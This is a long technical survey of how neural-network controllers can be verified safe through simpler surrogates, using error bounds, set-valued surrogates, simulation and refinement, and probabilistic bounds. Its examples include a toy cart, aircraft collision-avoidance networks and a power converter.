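For the cart with the surrogate −0.5x, we pair any two positions that are at most 2ε apart. After one step, they are at most 0.5 · 2ε + ε = 2ε apart, so they are still a pair. The network's loop and the surrogate's loop are therefore approximately bisimilar with precision 2ε. If the surrogate keeps the cart more than 2ε away from the ends of the track, the network keeps it on the track.

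In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) applied the term "approximate bisimulation" to feedforward networks. These networks have no memory, so there are no state transitions to match. The definition therefore requires only that the two networks' outputs on the same input differ by at most ε, which is the uniform error bound. Xiang and Shao compute this bound by joining the two networks into one that outputs their difference, then bounding that output.

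Approximate bisimilarity is a weaker property for two networks than for two closed loops. A controller that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 0.01 are approximately bisimilar as networks with precision 0.01, but when each controls a cart in a closed loop, the distance between the carts grows by 0.01 at every step.

### What a given error bound is worth

In one example, Xiang and Shao generated a random network with five hidden layers of 50 units and trained a network with two layers of 10 units to imitate it. They proved that the large network's output always lies within 26.1227 of the small network's. They plot the outputs but do not state their range, and the bound means little without it.

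If a network's outputs span an interval of width W, replacing the network with the constant at the middle of that interval gives an error of at most W/2. The small network's bound of 26.12 is therefore better than the constant's only if the outputs span more than about 52. The bound is fairly tight if they span 5,000, but if they span 60, it guarantees little more accuracy than the constant.

For a specific property, the bound has to be smaller than the surrogate's safety margin. Xiang and Shao tested this on 27 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. They compressed each to two layers of 10, enlarged the unsafe set of outputs by ε, and checked an open-loop property. The results were:

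| Result with the small network | Networks | Range of ε | Time to verify the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s |
| No verdict, original safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s |
| No verdict, original unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s |

No unsafe network passed, as the method guarantees. Of the 24 safe networks, the 18 with an ε of at most 0.0254 passed, and the six with a larger ε did not.

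Xiang and Shao report a significant reduction in total verification time. Checking all 27 small networks took only 13 seconds, but nine gave no verdict, so their originals still have to be verified directly. By their figures, the total is then about 1,805 seconds, 19% less than the 2,238 seconds needed to verify all the originals. The table doesn't list a separate time for computing ε, which involves the full network. Some of the networks that took longest to verify also had some of the largest values of ε, so compression failed on networks where it would have saved the most time.

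In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023), the same authors put the error bound inside a feedback loop. At each control step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the set of actions that the small network can take from the current set of states.
2. It enlarges this set in every direction to allow for the error.
3. It computes all states that the plant can reach under these actions before the next control step.

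They tested it on a cruise controller that has to keep its distance when the car in front brakes. They replaced a network with five layers of 20 units by one with two layers of 5, with an error of at most 1.0234 in the commanded acceleration. Computing the reachable sets over three seconds of driving, or 300 control steps, took 1.1 seconds instead of 12.4. The 1.1 seconds does not seem to include computing the error bound, which they describe as a one-time offline calculation.

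An error of 1.0234 is about half the size of the front car's braking command, but the scenario can tolerate it. On its own, it shifts the car by at most 4.6 metres in three seconds. The cars start at least 83 metres apart, and the required distance at their initial speed is about 52 metres. Over a minute, the same error could shift the car by as much as 1.8 kilometres if the controller did not correct it.

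The paper defines ρ as the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, but step 2 mistakenly enlarges the set by only ρ/2 on each side, which is unsound. If the small network outputs 0 and the original outputs 1, then ρ is 1, and an interval of 0.5 on either side of 0 doesn't contain the original's output, so the radius has to be ρ. In the paper's plots, the sets computed with the small network enclose those computed with the original, but a radius of ρ/2 doesn't guarantee this.

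### A network that imitates a stable controller

The disturbance argument does not require the surrogate to be the simpler controller. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) start with a baseline policy that is known to be stable but is slow to compute, and deploy a candidate policy, usually a neural network, that imitates it.

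The baseline is model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller solves an optimisation problem to find the best sequence of actions for the next few steps, then applies only the first. Solving the problem can take too long on a cheap chip that has to act 10,000 times a second.

Schwan and colleagues' first method uses a robust form of MPC that tolerates any disturbance of the action up to a chosen size. For linear plants, if the network's worst-case error is no larger than that, the network also keeps the state and action within their limits and brings the system into a small set around the target. They compute the error with a mixed-integer program, much as one would to compare two networks. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit and another for each inequality constraint in the MPC problem, which indicates whether that constraint is active at the optimum.

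As with the cart, a bounded error guarantees only that the system gets close to the target. To guarantee convergence to the target itself, the theorem requires switching to a simple linear controller once the system is inside the small set. An earlier version of the paper claimed stability without this switch.

The method was applied to a power converter with two state variables (current and voltage) and one action (the share of time for which a switch is on). The robust controller could tolerate disturbances of up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on 5,000 samples, had a worst-case error of 0.073. Because this error is below 0.1, the robust controller's guarantee also holds for the network over the whole region in which that controller works.

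The second method does not need a robust baseline. It uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. For the cart under −0.5x, x² is one. Here the Lyapunov function is J*(x), the lowest total cost that MPC can plan for from state x. Let u be the network's action in x. There must be a plan that starts with u and satisfies

J(plan) − J*(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − c‖x‖²

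where ℓ(x, u) is the cost of the current step and c is a small positive number. Once the system has taken the step, its cost ℓ(x, u) is in the past, and the rest of the plan is still available. The lowest cost from the next state is therefore at most J*(x) − c‖x‖², so J* has decreased. (The argument also needs a standard condition on how the plan ends.) In other words, the network may choose a worse action than MPC as long as the loss is smaller than the cost of one step.

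This condition takes into account where an error occurs and its effect. A different network on the same converter had a worst-case error of 0.24, almost a quarter of the action's full range, which occurred near the edge of the allowed voltages. Its baseline was ordinary MPC, not designed to tolerate such errors, so the first method did not apply. The second method still proved stability in a region around the target, but the part of that region that Schwan and colleagues could compute explicitly was very conservative.

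Schwan and colleagues also compared the second approach with an earlier method by Fabiani and Goulart, which uses the worst-case error and the Lipschitz constant of the error. The test system was a double integrator, in which the action changes a velocity and the velocity changes a position. The earlier method required an error below 0.1673 to prove that the system gets near the target, and the larger networks achieved this. It required an error below 0.0010 to prove convergence to the target, and none of the networks achieved this. Schwan and colleagues proved convergence for most of the networks, including some very small ones, by checking directly that J* decreases.

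All these methods need much more computation as networks grow. In the earlier version of the paper, Schwan and colleagues found that the time to compute the worst-case error increased exponentially with the number of layers and units. On larger networks, checking stability was quicker than computing the error, even though the stability check is a harder type of problem.

### A surrogate trained for stability

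One can train a surrogate to be stable instead of proving that it is close to its expert. Xie, Krupa and Bemporad do this in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026). Their expert combines MPC with a filter that estimates the state from noisy measurements. The surrogate is a recurrent network that computes actions directly from the measurements and is trained on data from 100 runs of the expert.

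The training objective penalises differences from the expert's actions, but it also includes a candidate Lyapunov function V, which the algorithm learns at the same time. V may increase at a single step as long as it decreases over two steps in the following sense:

τV(two steps later) + V(one step later) − (1 + τ)V(now) ≤ −S(now)

Here S is a positive function and τ is a learned weight. With τ = 0 this is the ordinary requirement that V decreases at every step.

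On a simulated chemical reactor, the surrogate took 0.06 milliseconds per action, compared with 193 for the expert. Xie and colleagues then simulated 150,000 runs with the surrogate in control. In every run, the temperature and concentration stayed within their limits, and the Lyapunov condition held, with an allowance for measurement noise. So, with 99.9999% confidence, the probability that a new run from the same distribution violates the temperature or concentration limits is at most one in 10,000. The same bound applies separately to the Lyapunov condition.

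This guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the surrogate. A second experiment shows why such a guarantee should not be applied to the expert. Xie and colleagues weakened the expert by letting it plan only one step ahead, then trained two surrogates on its runs, one with the Lyapunov terms and one by imitation alone. All three controllers reached the target from 1,208 of 2,000 starts, and all three failed from 691. Only the surrogate trained with the Lyapunov terms succeeded from the other 101, so a proof that it reaches the target from those starts would not hold for the expert. This mismatch is not a problem if engineers deploy the surrogate, as Xie and colleagues intend.

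### Actions chosen from a list

A uniform error bound works well for continuous actions because a small error in the action usually has a small effect on the next state. But if a controller chooses from a list of actions, two of them can be far apart, and there may be no action in between.

Suppose the cart can only move 0.5 left or right at each step. The surrogate moves it right when x ≤ 0 and left when x > 0, while the network switches at x = 0.01. They disagree on only 0.5% of the track, and the network is safe because the furthest it moves the cart from there is 0.51. But wherever they disagree, their actions differ by 1, so ε has to be 1. A disturbance of that size can take the cart from 1 to 1.5 under the surrogate, so the proof fails.

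If the actions on the list are all at least Δ apart, the error in each state is either zero or at least Δ. A proven bound below Δ means exact equivalence, while a bound of Δ or more allows the wrong action in every state. For this cart, Δ is 1 and the loop tolerates errors of up to 0.5, so only exact equivalence is enough. Continuous controllers can have almost the same problem. If a network's output changes steeply from full left to full right, a surrogate that switches slightly too early or too late has an error close to the full range.

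Bounding the scores instead of the actions helps only in states where the network's best action has a clear lead. Near a tie, the proof still has to allow for more than one action.

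## Set-valued surrogates and why they are sound

A surrogate that returns one action per state will usually differ from its network in some states. A set-valued surrogate avoids this by returning every action the network might take. If a safety proof covers all the actions in these sets, it also covers the network, even when the surrogate is much simpler.

### The remark that proposes sets

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed this in 2020, in a short remark about the soundness of their search for bad taxi runs. If the search finds no violation, that result applies only to the decision trees. Extending it to the network requires a guarantee about how the trees and the network are related.

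The remark gives two examples of such a guarantee. In the first, the trees and the network choose the same action in every state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, and expect it to require a "huge" surrogate, which would bring back the original problem. In the second, the surrogate returns a set of actions that contains the network's action in every state. They are more optimistic about finding small surrogates of this kind. They state that this guarantee would make both their search for violations and one of their methods for constructing controllers sound. The remark contains no proof, and they leave obtaining such surrogates to future work.

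Clarke, Grumberg and Long raised similar doubts about exact models in *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994). They simplified models of programs and digital circuits before verifying them, and in their experience, requiring the simplified model to match the original exactly "generally allows very little simplification".

### The transfer theorem

Write π(s) for the network's action in state s and Σ(s) for the set of actions that the surrogate allows there. Let K be a set of states that includes all the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones. Suppose that two conditions hold for every state s in K:

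1. Every action in Σ(s) takes the plant to a state in K.
2. The network's action π(s) is in Σ(s).

Then the network never leaves K, so it is safe for all time.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The run starts in K. Suppose that after some number of steps it is in a state s in K. By condition 2, π(s) is one of the actions in Σ(s). By condition 1, all of those actions lead to states in K, so the next state is in K as well. (If the plant involves chance or disturbances, condition 1 has to hold for every possible next state.)

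Condition 1 requires K to be an inductive invariant under every action the surrogate allows. It involves only the surrogate and the plant, so a closed-loop tool doesn't have to process the network. Condition 2, containment, involves only the surrogate and the network, so a network verifier doesn't need a model of the plant. Marzari and colleagues describe verifiers that bound a policy's outputs on a region of states, and these bounds can serve as the surrogate's action sets. If engineers retrain the network, they need to recheck only condition 2, as long as the new network's actions still lie in the old sets.

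As with exact agreement, containment has to hold only on K, which is weaker than the condition in the remark. For a search over a fixed number of steps, it has to hold only in the states that the surrogate can reach within those steps.

Containment requires the set to include the network's action, but the set may also include any number of actions that the network never takes. These extra actions can make condition 1 fail, but they can't make the conclusion false. Omitting the network's action can make it false. If Σ omits the cart network's action at x = 0.91, where the spike is, condition 1 may well hold even though the network drives the cart off the track. In the extreme case where Σ(s) is empty, condition 1 is trivially true at s, but condition 2 fails there.

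The theorem also holds for recurrent networks, whose actions depend on earlier observations, if Σ(s) includes every action the network could take in s after any possible history. Proving that Σ(s) does so is harder than bounding the outputs of a network without memory.

The bounded model checking of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues needs little change to handle sets. In their formula, each path down the tree implies a single action. With sets, it would imply that the action is one of those in a list. The number of paths, which they identify as the main bottleneck, would stay the same, but the search could still take longer because the solver would have more runs to rule out.

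### Simulation and refinement

Computer scientists have long used arguments of this form to relate a detailed system to a simpler one. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner (1971) defined what it means for one program to simulate another and gave a technique for proving that it does. He noted an analogy with Floyd's method for proving programs correct.

Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, bring many versions of the idea into one framework. The simplest version is a refinement, which maps each state of the detailed system to a state of the simpler one such that:

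- starting states map to starting states
- for every step of the detailed system, the simpler system has a step, or a sequence of steps, between the corresponding states with the same visible actions.

They prove that every visible behaviour of the detailed system is then also a behaviour of the simpler one. Here the network's loop is the detailed system, the surrogate's loop is the simpler one, and each state maps to itself. When the network takes the action π(s), containment ensures that the surrogate allows it too, so both loops can take the same step.

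Lynch and Vaandrager also define a weak refinement, which requires steps to correspond only in states that satisfy invariants already proved. They observe that real verification projects almost always prove some invariants first and use them this way. If K is the surrogate's invariant, the condition on steps becomes containment on K.

The surrogate has to match the network's moves. Bisimulation would also require the network to match the surrogate's moves. Without that requirement, the surrogate can be simpler.

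If the network refines one surrogate and that surrogate refines a coarser one, the network also refines the coarser one. One can therefore prune a set-valued tree by replacing a branch with a single leaf that allows every action in the branch, and containment still holds without a new check of the network. Pruning an exactly equivalent tree this way would usually break the equivalence.

Control theorists also use set-valued controllers, usually when simplifying the plant. In *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017), a safety controller for a simplified plant returns a set of inputs. A suitable map from real states to simplified ones turns this controller into a safety controller for the real plant.

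### Exact equivalence and error bounds as special cases

Let g be an ordinary surrogate that returns one action for each state. If Σ(s) contains only g(s), containment means that the network takes that action in state s. Exact equivalence is therefore the special case of containment in which every set Σ(s) has one element.

If Σ(s) is the ball of radius ε around the surrogate's action g(s), which for the cart is an interval of length 2ε, then containment is the same as the uniform error bound. Condition 1 then means that the loop stays in K under any disturbance of up to ε, as in the disturbance argument.

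General sets don't have to be centred on anything or have the same size everywhere. This helps with the safe controller u = −1.2x, for which the error-bound proof failed because it didn't account for the direction of the difference. A set-valued surrogate can allow only the actions between −1.2x and −0.5x. The next position then lies between −0.2x and 0.5x, so the cart stays on the track.

### The cart with one, two and three leaves

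Consider all networks that stay within 0.1 of −0.5x on the track. The simplest set-valued tree for them returns one interval of actions per leaf. To find a leaf's interval, take the values of −0.5x on the leaf and extend them by 0.1 at each end. Adding the leaf's interval of positions to its interval of actions gives the possible next positions:

| Tree | Leaf | Allowed actions | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
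| One leaf | −1 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| Two leaves | −1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0.6 | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| | 0 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.1 | −0.6 to 1.1 |
| Three leaves | −1 to −0.5 | 0.15 to 0.6 | −0.85 to 0.1 |
| | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.35 to 0.35 | −0.85 to 0.85 |
| | 0.5 to 1 | −0.6 to −0.15 | −0.1 to 0.85 |

All three trees satisfy containment, but only the third is precise enough to prove safety. With one leaf, a cart at 1 may move another 0.6 to the right. With two leaves, it may still move 0.1 to the right, because the same leaf also covers positions near the middle, where that action is possible. With three leaves, every action allowed near an end of the track pushes the cart inward, and every next position is within 0.85 of the middle. The whole track is therefore an inductive invariant, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

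The three-leaf tree is less precise than the formula −0.5x with an error bound. If the error bound is ε instead of 0.1, the furthest next position is 0.75 + ε, so the tree is enough to prove safety for ε up to 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the formula. Smaller leaves recover most of the difference, and with 50 equal leaves ε can be as large as 0.48.

The spiked network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.91. The rightmost leaf allows only actions from −0.6 to −0.15, so containment fails. Adding 0.5 to the leaf's set restores containment, but then condition 1 fails, because the cart can move from 0.91 to 1.41.

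The result changes if the cart always starts within 0.85 of the middle. The interval from −0.85 to 0.85 is also an inductive invariant for the three-leaf tree. Between those positions the network with the spike outputs exactly −0.5x, so containment holds on this smaller K. By the theorem, the network is therefore safe from these starts, although its error over the whole track is about 0.96.

### Actions chosen from a list

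Sets are especially useful when the controller chooses from a list of actions, because a uniform error bound is then either zero or at least as large as the gap between two actions. The error-bound proof failed for the cart that can only move 0.5 left or right, with a network that switches from right to left at x = 0.01. A set-valued surrogate can allow only "right" up to 0, both actions from 0 to 0.02, and only "left" above that. The cart then ends at most 0.52 from 0 when it starts in the middle leaf, and at most 0.5 from 0 when it starts in the others. The proof succeeds even though the surrogate does not reproduce the network's exact switching point.

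The same approach handles slanted borders, which a tree with single-variable tests can't reproduce exactly. Suppose a network pushes left when x₁ + x₂ > 0 and right otherwise, with both variables between −1 and 1. If we cut this square into a 10 × 10 grid, the border runs diagonally through ten cells, and the network takes a single action throughout each of the other 90. The surrogate therefore needs both actions in only ten cells. On a 100 × 100 grid, it would need both in 100 of 10,000 cells.

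Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) give a real example in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. Their controller for the car in the valley has five hidden layers of 30 units and chooses between pushing left, pushing right and idling. They divided the car's positions and velocities into 341,523 cells and computed the set of actions the network can take in each. The analysis then assumes that the network might take any of a cell's actions anywhere in that cell, so these sets define a set-valued surrogate. The sets contain 344,127 actions in total, so at most 2,604 cells, under 1%, have more than one action.

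### Which results carry over to the network

When containment holds, every run of the network's loop is also a run of the surrogate's loop, which usually has some extra runs. Anything true of all the surrogate's runs is therefore true of all the network's runs. In 1994, Clarke and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. The theorem covers every property that the logic can express using "on all runs" and never "on some run". Their simplified models merge states instead of adding actions, but they also have all the original runs and some extra ones.

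Safety is a property of this kind, and so is reaching a goal, if every allowed run reaches it. Under the three-leaf tree, a cart to the right of 0.5 moves at least 0.15 to the left at each step and never past −0.1, and the left side mirrors this. So a cart starting at either end of the track comes within 0.5 of the middle in at most four steps. This bound holds for every network within 0.1 of −0.5x. Such networks actually need at most two steps, so the surrogate's bound is correct but loose.

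Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their network gets the car to the top of the hill from every starting position and velocity. They began with all the cells and repeatedly computed which ones the car could still occupy, until only the goal was left. The guarantee holds under a disturbance of up to 0.25 in the control input, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Extra runs can also prevent a proof that the goal is reached. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. A simplified model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can lead to "go", so the model has a run that never returns to red, although the real light always does. The three-leaf tree has the same weakness with smaller goals. It allows the cart to alternate between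 0.4 and 0.75 forever, although every network within 0.1 of −0.5x brings the cart within 0.3 of the middle in three steps.

Upper bounds on failure probability carry over too, if the analysis always assumes the worst allowed action. Let P(s, k) be the bound on the probability of failure within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and P(s, 0) is 0 if s is safe. For a safe state and k of at least 1,

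P(s, k) = the maximum, over all actions in Σ(s), of the average of P(s', k − 1)

where the average is over the possible next states s', weighted by their probabilities. The network's own action is one of those in the maximum, so by induction on k its failure probability is never higher than P(s, k).

For example, suppose that each step has a one in 100,000 chance of a gust that pushes the cart an extra 0.2 in one direction. Under the three-leaf tree, a cart anywhere on the track moves to within 0.85 of the middle if there is no gust, so only a gust can cause a failure. The probability of failure over 100 steps is therefore at most 0.1%. The true probability for these networks is zero, because they move the cart to within 0.6 of the middle and a gust adds only 0.2.

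This kind of bound could replace the vacuous bound of 4.2 for the drone teams of Farooq and Iqbal, who leave tighter analytical bounds to future work. If each leaf allowed every action that the drone's network can output there, the worst-case collision probability would be an upper bound for the networks, without being multiplied by the number of steps. But the statistical model of the other drones would also have to be conservative, and the worst-case probability could be far above the 0.3% they computed.

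### Which results do not carry over

A good run of the surrogate may not be a run of the network. The three-leaf tree allows a cart at 0.3 to move to 0 and stay there. The network u = −0.5x + 0.05 outputs an allowed action at every position, but it moves the cart to 0.2, then 0.15, and gradually towards 0.1. Clarke and colleagues (1994) point out that a path in a simplified model with extra behaviour may not exist in the original system.

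Optimality doesn't carry over either, because the surrogate's best allowed action may be much better than the one the network takes. The network can therefore perform poorly even though Σ includes an optimal controller. The worst allowed actions give a lower bound on the network's expected reward, by the same argument as for failure probability, but this bound may be too low to be useful.

A violation found with the surrogate is also inconclusive. With the two-leaf tree, a cart at 1 can move right by 0.1 and leave the track. But networks within 0.1 of −0.5x move it left by at least 0.4 from there, so the counterexample is spurious for all of them. When the plant is deterministic, running the network from the counterexample's starting state shows whether it fails from there. If it doesn't, it might still fail from another starting state.

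The usual response is to refine the simplified model and try again. Clarke and colleagues automated this in 2000. Their algorithm finds the first point at which the real system can't follow the counterexample, then splits the simplified state there to remove the spurious run. Finding the split that adds the fewest states is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that gives a good but not always optimal split. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, the algorithm needed three refinements to find a subtle error that direct verification had failed to find. For the cart, the corresponding refinement cuts the two leaves at −0.5 and 0.5. Merging the two inner pieces then gives the three-leaf tree.

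### A surrogate that allows everything

Containment alone is an empty guarantee, because a surrogate that allows every action in every state satisfies it for any network. With that surrogate, however, condition 1 requires the plant to stay safe whatever the controller does, and for the cart this fails at the first step. An overly loose surrogate can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one. If condition 1 does hold with every action allowed, the plant is safe under any controller, so the network does not need to be verified for that property.

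The second method that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention in their remark illustrates the problem with a surrogate that allows too many moves. The method constructs a controller for a bus that must travel between two stations without hitting a taxi. If the taxi can make any move, it can park at one of the stations, and no bus controller can succeed. The method finds a controller by restricting the taxi to the moves that the trees return. To cover a taxi driven by the network, the trees would have to return sets that include the network's moves, but each extra move might give the taxi another way to block the bus.

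Every safe network has a tight enough surrogate, since Σ(s) can contain just the network's own action and K can be the set of states that the network reaches. But that surrogate is as complicated as the network, so a useful one must also be small. The three-leaf tree is much simpler than the network and still tight enough, though only for a cart with one state variable.

Even a few states with two allowed actions can make a proof fail if the plant can stay in those states. Suppose a robot drives towards a post and moves 0.1 to the left or right at each step. The network steers left if the robot is left of centre and right otherwise, so the robot keeps moving to the same side and passes the post. If the surrogate allows both actions within 0.1 of the centre, it also allows the robot to alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 until it hits the post. Allowing both actions only within 0.04 of the centre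 prevents this, because any step then takes the robot out of that strip, where the only allowed action moves it further from the centre.

Coarse cells caused a similar problem for Julian and Kochenderfer, even where the network had only one action. On one part of the hill, pushing right only just overcomes gravity, and with large cells the analysis would have shown the car getting stuck there. So they split every cell that the car might not leave in one step. This is partly why a problem with two state variables ended up with 341,523 cells, and they warn that the number can grow explosively in higher dimensions.

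## Computing action sets that contain the network's choice

A network verifier can compute a surrogate's action sets from the network, one region of states at a time, so that each set is guaranteed to contain the network's choice for every state in its region. The difficulty is making the sets small enough for a safety proof without using an enormous number of regions. One can also fix the sets in advance, from the plant alone.

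### The basic algorithm

The simplest method is for controllers that choose from a list of actions:

1. Divide the state space into boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell and each action, ask a network verifier whether the network chooses that action anywhere in the cell. The actions with the answer "yes" form the cell's set.
3. For each action in a cell's set, compute all states that the plant can reach in one step from anywhere in the cell, and mark every cell that overlaps them.
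4. Begin with the cells that contain starting states, and repeat step 3 for newly marked cells until no new ones appear. If no marked cell contains an unsafe state, the network is safe.

The queries in step 2 resemble the leaf-by-leaf check of a tree, except that neither answer is a failure. A "yes" adds an action to the set.

In the cart example, each action moves the cart 0.5 left or right, and the network chooses right up to x = 0.01 and left beyond that. If the interval from −1 to 1 is split into two cells at 0, the network can choose either action in the cell from 0 to 1. The algorithm must then allow a move right from anywhere in that cell, including from 1 to 1.5, so the proof fails. With four equal cells, both actions are possible only in the cell from 0 to 0.5. A move right from there ends at 1 at most, so the proof succeeds.

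Step 2 needs a verifier because sampling can miss an action. Julian and Kochenderfer compared sampling with verification on their controller for the car in the valley. Testing 100 random states per cell took 173 seconds and missed one action in one of the 341,523 cells, an omission that could have hidden a failure. The verifier ReluVal found every action in 73 seconds. Reluplex, an older verifier, took about 16 hours and added three actions that the network takes just outside the cells concerned but not inside them. These extra actions don't affect soundness.

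Computing the reachable cells afterwards took only a couple of seconds, so nearly all the work was in bounding the network.

### Proving that two aircraft do not collide

The same paper applies the algorithm to VerticalCAS, a system that tells a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. VerticalCAS is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The state of VerticalCAS consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft, the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally, and the previous advisory. Every second, the system issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each previous advisory has its own network, with five hidden layers of 20 units.

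Julian and Kochenderfer used 230 intervals of altitude, 43 intervals of climb rate, 41 values of remaining time and the nine previous advisories, giving 3.65 million cells. With nine possible advisories per cell, this required 32.8 million queries. Reluplex answered them in 175 processor-hours.

The resulting proof shows that the aircraft will be more than 100 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. It assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot's acceleration stays within given limits. For example, the pilot must accelerate at between g/4 and g/3 after an ordinary climb or descent advisory, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The proof fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2.

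The guarantee also fails if the pilot can take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is slightly below the other one, and the system advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, may climb and end up above the other aircraft. The system then reverses its advice, but the pilot may now be following the earlier instruction to descend. This cycle can continue until the aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

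The networks' own advice can produce the cycle when pilots respond slowly, so the fault does not come from a coarse surrogate. An open-loop query about a single advisory would not reveal the cycle.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

This analysis returns either "unreachable" or "possibly reachable", so it cannot certify the system as safe even if a collision requires a very unlikely series of accelerations. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore computes an upper bound on the probability of a collision.

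They turn the cells and their action sets into a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. As before, the bound assumes the worst action in each cell's set. For a single action, each random outcome can lead to several cells, because it depends on where in the original cell the system started. The algorithm uses the worst of them. For example, suppose that an action has two outcomes:

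- With probability 0.99, the system moves to one of two cells whose bounds are 0 and 0.02.
- With probability 0.01, it moves to one of two cells whose bounds are 0.1 and 0.5.

The action's bound is then 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.025.

Katz and colleagues' algorithm starts with one large cell of the state space and splits cells where the network can choose more than one action, down to a minimum size. Before calling the verifier on a cell, it runs the network at the cell's corners. If the corners give different actions, it can split the cell without a query. Computing the action sets this way took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for uniform cells.

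These sets alone gave a useless bound. In a test with the other aircraft descending at a constant 90 feet per second, the bound on the collision probability was 1. The algorithm then also split cells from which a single outcome could lead to cells with very different bounds:

| Difference that triggers a split | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such splitting | 340,000 | 157 s | 1 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1 |
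| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 min | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, also between actions | 12 million | 106 min | 0.0268 |

The last row adds a rule that splits a cell when two of its allowed actions have very different bounds. The rule made little difference, so most of the imprecision came from the plant's movement between cells, not from the action sets. Tighter bounds on the network would therefore not have helped much.

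On the full problem, the probability of a collision is at most 6.05% for any encounter that begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. If both aircraft start in level flight, it is at most 4.73%. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

A bound of 6% is far too weak to certify an airliner, but the pilot model is deliberately pessimistic. The modeled pilot responds late and, at each step, has a 20% chance of accelerating in the opposite direction to the advisory. For level flight, the bound also stayed close to the frequencies Katz and colleagues found in simulations, so much of the 6% probably comes from the pilot model rather than the cells. *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to controllers that choose their actions at random.

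### Polynomials with an error interval

If the network outputs the action itself, a verifier can compute an interval of actions for each cell. But a plain interval loses the link between state and action, as in the first analysis of the cart.

Suppose the cart's network has a single unit and outputs u = −0.6 tanh(x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. On the track, the output lies between −0.457 and 0.457. If the action set is just this interval, it allows a cart at 1 to move to 1.457, although the network would move it to 0.543.

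The alternative is to write the action as a polynomial in the state plus a small interval for the error. For this network, −0.5x is a good polynomial, and the error interval follows in three steps:

1. Compare the network with −0.5x at positions 0.01 apart. The largest difference is 0.043, at the ends of the track.
2. Bound how quickly the difference can change. The network's slope lies between −0.6 and 0, so the difference has a slope of at most 0.5 in size.
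3. No position is more than 0.005 from a tested one, so the difference can be at most 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 larger between the tested positions.

The error is therefore at most 0.046 everywhere on the track. The next position is within 0.046 of 0.5x, and so within 0.546 of the middle. A single cell is thus enough to prove that the cart is safe.

Smaller cells do not remove the weakness of plain intervals. Near the middle of the track, the actions on a cell of width w span about 0.6w. If the analysis combines any of these actions with any position in the cell, the next positions span about 1.6w, whereas the true ones span only about 0.4w. Nearby positions therefore appear to spread apart at each step, although they actually move closer together.

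This is the uniform error bound again, but each region has its own polynomial and its own error. Three well-known methods differ mainly in how they obtain them:

- Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), whose earlier tool Sherlock computes output ranges, fit a polynomial to sampled outputs by regression. They then compute a rigorous bound on the gap between the polynomial and the network.
- ReachNN (2019) uses Bernstein polynomials, which it constructs from the network's values on a grid. A limit on the network's slope then gives an error bound, as in the cart example.
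- POLAR (2022) works through the network layer by layer. It replaces each unit's activation function by a polynomial with an error interval and combines the results.

In a layer-by-layer method, a higher-degree polynomial can approximate each ReLU unit more closely. If a unit's weighted sum z ranges from −1 to 1, the best straight line, 0.5z + 0.25, has an error of up to 0.25, while the best quadratic, 0.5z² + 0.5z + 0.0625, has an error of at most 0.0625. But with quadratics the calculation has to carry more terms from layer to layer, so tools discard the smallest ones and enlarge the error interval to cover them.

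CORA also encloses activation functions between polynomials, but its sets still grew out of control in ARCH-COMP's spacecraft problem. Polynomials also suit smooth controllers better than ones with sudden jumps. A low-degree polynomial can't follow the cart's spike, so the error interval must be wide on a region containing the spike.

### Splitting only the cells that matter

A fine grid wastes computation on states that don't affect safety. Refinement avoids this by starting with a few large cells and splitting only those that produce a spurious path to an unsafe state.

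Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, developed a method that suits this approach. A predicate is a condition on the state, such as x > 50, and two states belong to the same cell if the same predicates are true of both. For two cells and an action, a solver looks for a state in the first cell that meets two conditions:

- The action leads from this state to the second cell.
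- The network really chooses the action in this state.

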